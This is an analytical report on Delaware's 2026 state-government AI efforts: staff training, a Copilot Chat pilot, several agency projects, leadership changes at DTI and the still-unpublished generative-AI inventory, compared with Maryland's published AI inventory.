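In 2026 Delaware taught most of its workforce the basics of AI and began giving agencies Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant. Agencies also announced or proposed several other AI projects. The details are scattered across press releases and board slides. Of the tools they describe, only Copilot Chat is both clearly generative and already available to employees.

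### Training

The Department of Human Resources developed the state's AI courses with InnovateUS, which provides free online training for public servants. Employees take the courses, titled *Responsible AI for Public Professionals*, on the state's learning platform. The commission's training subcommittee recommended them, and they are the commission's most concrete result so far. In the March announcement from Delaware News, Governor Matt Meyer said the state must innovate in ways that are "practical, responsible, and without any job losses".

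That announcement described the courses only as available to employees. By May they were compulsory for the executive branch, with a deadline of 19 May, according to Delaware GEAR's *GEAR51 Board Meeting* (2026). Delaware GEAR's *GEAR52 Board Meeting* (2026), a set of slides for the board's July meeting, gives the results:

- About 81% of the employees assigned to read DTI's AI policy had read it.
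- About 70% of the employees assigned the courses had finished them.

The board met eight weeks after the deadline, although the figures may come from a staff meeting in early June. Either way, about three in ten people assigned the courses had not finished them. Some may have had more time, because the May deadline was for the executive branch and the July slides also include court employees. The General Assembly's staff do not appear in either set of slides.

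These percentages measure compliance, not AI use. An office where everyone finished the courses could have few chatbot users or many, and employees who skipped the courses may use AI heavily. The slides also don't say how many employees were assigned the courses, so readers can't calculate how many completed them.

The courses could have collected information for the inventory with little extra effort. A question at the end about which AI tools employees use, and for what, would have reached most of the executive branch within weeks. Some employees would not admit to their employer that they use an unapproved chatbot, so the answers would need to be anonymous, with only the agency recorded. Neither the announcement nor GEAR's updates mention such a question.

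### The Copilot Chat pilot

In July, DTI was piloting Copilot Chat, introducing it one agency at a time. The assistant answers questions and drafts or summarises text, so it is generative AI under the law. It also appears to be Enterprise GenAI under the state's policy.

DTI strongly recommended the training but did not require it for access to the assistant. This is consistent with the policy as Quinlan described it, which encouraged agencies to require training first. It fits less well with the state's decision to make the courses compulsory. Executive branch employees had to finish them by 19 May, but could miss the deadline and still receive the assistant.

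DTI's approach is defensible because staff who cannot get an approved assistant may turn to a public chatbot, which would put residents' data at greater risk. But Copilot Chat can also produce false statements, and the courses would teach employees to look for them. DTI could have dealt with both problems by giving new users access right away and suspending it if they did not finish the courses within a month.

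Delaware GEAR reported that the pilot had "guardrails in place" without describing them. The slides omit the names of the participating agencies, the number of users and the types of data they may enter. DTI must know which agencies it has given access, so it could quickly write that part of an inventory entry, but it would have to ask the agencies how their staff use the assistant.

### Other uses and plans

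The Delaware Department of Justice plans to use AI to extract data from old paper files. Its Data-Driven Decisions Lab publishes justice statistics on public dashboards, and had completed five of a planned eleven by July. The lab cannot analyse many older records in their current form. It intends to scan them, process them with Microsoft's Azure AI Document Intelligence, and load the extracted data into a database that feeds the dashboards. The lab listed this among its next steps but gave no date for the AI work.

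This project probably doesn't use generative AI. Software that finds a date or a charge on a scanned page and copies it into a database doesn't create new content, so the commission could leave it out of the inventory. But if the software misreads criminal sentences in a few hundred old files, the dashboards could give officials a false picture of how the state has punished a crime. The lab's staff would have to catch those mistakes, and the lab told GEAR's board that it has few dedicated staff, already struggles with inconsistent data and has to validate data by hand.

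The state has also publicised a much less sensitive use. The Office of Animal Welfare is using AI from Petco Love Lost to reunite lost pets with their families, according to a headline of 13 August 2026 in the news feed beside the Delaware Department of Technology and Information's *DTI Names Tina Donbeck Chief Technology Officer* (2026). The service presumably matches photographs of lost and found animals, which would not be generative AI either.

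It is less clear whether Delaware's new permit software uses AI. The state is working with a product called Infilla to speed up building and environmental permits. GEAR's slides list a combined application, a forum for sharing knowledge and a tool for reviewing permits, but do not describe any of these as AI. A review tool could easily include a feature that summarises applications or flags missing documents, so the commission would need to ask the agencies or the supplier before deciding whether to list it.

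In August, students built AI prototypes for the state at a three-day event at the University of Delaware. Ten agencies submitted problems for more than 40 students to work on, according to the Delaware Department of Technology and Information's *University of Delaware and State Agencies Team Up for AI Hackathon*. The agencies included the courts, the Department of Labor and the Division of Child Support Services, and their problems included records management, customer service and benefits administration. Agency employees worked alongside the students, and Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sent mentors.

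The announcement names the winning teams but doesn't describe what any of them built, so readers can't tell which prototypes used generative AI. DTI said only that it would evaluate promising ideas for future development. The announcement gives no indication that an agency has put a prototype into service.

The event showed that ten agencies will describe their AI needs in writing when asked. Sunita Chandrasekaran, the commission's vice chair, directs the university institute that hosted the event. She and DTI could send the same ten agencies a short form about the AI they already use.

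| Tool or project | Where | Status in 2026 | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Agencies that DTI has not named | Pilot in July | Yes |
| Azure AI Document Intelligence | Department of Justice | Planned, with no date | Probably not |
| Petco Love Lost | Office of Animal Welfare | In use by August | Probably not |
| Hackathon prototypes | Ten agencies | Ideas awaiting evaluation | Unknown |
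| Infilla permit software | Permitting agencies | Combined forms due in late 2026 | No mention of AI |

### Why these documents are not an inventory

Only Copilot Chat clearly belongs on the list the law requires, and even that entry would lack the agencies' names. The documents contain nothing about employees' use of public chatbots or about AI in the General Assembly's offices. For the courts, they show that employees took the training and that someone submitted a problem to the hackathon, but not which generative AI tools judges and clerks use.

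A list built from announcements would also be skewed towards uses that agencies are happy to advertise. An agency is much more likely to issue a press release about reuniting lost dogs with their owners than about a caseworker summarising abuse reports with a chatbot, although the chatbot use needs far more scrutiny. Whoever compiles an inventory should correct for this by asking every agency the same questions, including those with nothing to promote.

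None of the documents identifies a high-risk area. Several projects are close to fields the commission would probably want to consider, such as child support, benefits and criminal justice, but the descriptions lack the detail needed to judge the risk. For example, a press release could use "AI for the courts" to describe either a tool that drafts court-date reminders or one that summarises evidence for a judge.

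### Changes at DTI

DTI had three leaders in the first five months of 2026. Gregory Lane resigned as CIO in January, according to StateScoop's *Delaware hires former federal agency CIO as state's new chief technology officer*. Jordan Schulties filled in until Bob Osmond, previously Virginia's CIO, took over on 7 May.

The job of running DTI's AI team may have changed hands too. Tina Donbeck, who took charge of the team in August, had been chief AI officer at the federal International Development Finance Corporation, according to DTI. Eight weeks later, DTI gave Donbeck's title, chief technology officer, to Greg Godbout, whom Osmond praised for his experience with AI (Delaware Department of Technology and Information, *DTI Names Greg Godbout Chief Technology Officer*, 2026). No explanation for the change was found, and it is unclear whether Godbout also took over the AI team.

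This turnover may have slowed any work on an inventory in 2026, because a new CIO has to learn what the commission needs and which employees can help. It doesn't explain the earlier delay, since Lane was in office for the commission's first 18 months.

### The inventory's status in late 2026

In March 2026, the state still regarded the inventory as the commission's job. In the training announcement, Delaware News listed "conducting a statewide inventory of generative AI use to identify high-risk areas" among the commission's duties. Doing the inventory first to find the high-risk areas is sensible, and the law allows but does not require that order. Delaware News did not report whether the commission had started the inventory.

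No published inventory was found as of early December 2026. The lack of one on the commission's website is only weak evidence that none exists, because the site is poorly maintained. At the end of May, its home page still advertised three subcommittee meetings from October 2025 as upcoming. The Delaware Department of Technology and Information keeps a more current collection of AI news, which had three items in mid-November: Godbout's appointment, the hackathon and an A- for Delaware in a national survey of states' digital services.

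GEAR's slides reveal more. A GEAR team reviews significant statewide projects at each of its meetings, and the team's standing agenda includes an item called "Artificial Intelligence Training and Models". The inventory is not a separate item, and it does not appear in the AI updates for May or July. DTI could be compiling a list without reporting it to GEAR, but a project that needs answers from every agency would be an obvious candidate for that agenda.

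The commission's minutes might settle the question. The commission scheduled full meetings for 23 January, 24 April, 24 July and 23 October 2026. GEAR's slides record the April date and 5 June, which was not on the schedule and may have been a subcommittee meeting or an extra meeting. Web searches found no minutes for any of these meetings. The October minutes would be the most useful, because the October meeting was the last one scheduled before the commission's next annual report, due by 31 December.

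GEAR's annual report may also include AI projects that agencies have finished. GEAR planned to post it on 10 November and asked contributors to describe the problem they had tackled, their solution and the measured results. DTI's budget requests could show what the state pays for AI tools, but not how employees use them.

### Maryland's published inventory

Neighbouring Maryland has published the kind of list that Delaware lacks. In February 2026, the Maryland Department of Information Technology told a Senate committee that the state's first AI inventory was online (*Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). The department's *AI Inventory* covers more kinds of technology than Delaware's law requires, from automated note-taking to systems that agencies maintain themselves, whether or not they are generative.

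Maryland Code's *§ 3.5-803* requires each unit of state government to inventory its high-risk AI systems, first by 1 December 2025 and regularly after that, and to send the results to the Maryland Department of Information Technology in the format it chooses. The department's *AI Responsible Use Policy* more broadly requires agencies to add AI uses to the inventory once they are "in production or use". Each executive agency also appoints a person to lead its work on AI, so the department knows whom to ask about a missing entry. Delaware's commission has no comparable deadline, format or list of contacts for AI.

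When a Maryland agency proposes a use of AI through the state's intake process, the state rates the risk against its policies on responsible AI and data classification. Low-risk proposals move ahead faster. The Maryland Department of Information Technology and the agency work together on a closer review of high-risk ones, according to the department's *Request Software or Technology*.

Agencies have a reason to rate their own tools as harmless, because a high-risk rating brings more work and possibly bad publicity. If Delaware's commission asked agencies to list their high-risk uses without defining the term or checking the answers, it could get an almost empty list that revealed little about the actual risks. Asking for every use and having someone outside the agency rate it would be more reliable. The commission's law already calls for listing every generative use, so the commission would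 need to add only the outside rating.

The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Maryland AI Use Cases* groups its entries by agency and gives each a system, a title and a sentence or so on its purpose. One agency intends to use a chatbot to answer the public's questions about programmes and application status, and a product called FirstTouchAI to automate reports of caseworkers' contacts with clients. A Maryland resident can therefore learn that AI may help write the record of a conversation with a caseworker, and can ask the agency how it checks that record.

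The list has faults that Delaware should avoid. Some titles are confusing. FirstTouchAI is listed as a "Generative Research Assistant", and Amazon Bedrock, which the technology department wants for building and testing AI applications, is listed as "Client Interaction Reporting". Counting uses by title would therefore give odd results. Many descriptions begin with what an agency "intends" to do, so readers can't tell whether a system is in use or only planned. The three columns omit the kind of data involved and the risk rating the state assigns. The Maryland Department of Information Technology names suppliers on a separate page, *Systems and Software in Use*.

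Maryland may also have had an easier task, because the policy's instructions are for executive agencies, while Delaware's commission must also cover the courts and the legislature. But Delaware is a much smaller state, and it could start with the executive branch and add the other two later. Maryland's three columns, plus a status, a risk rating and the type of data, would make a workable form. DTI could fill in most of the first row, for Copilot Chat, from what it already knows.
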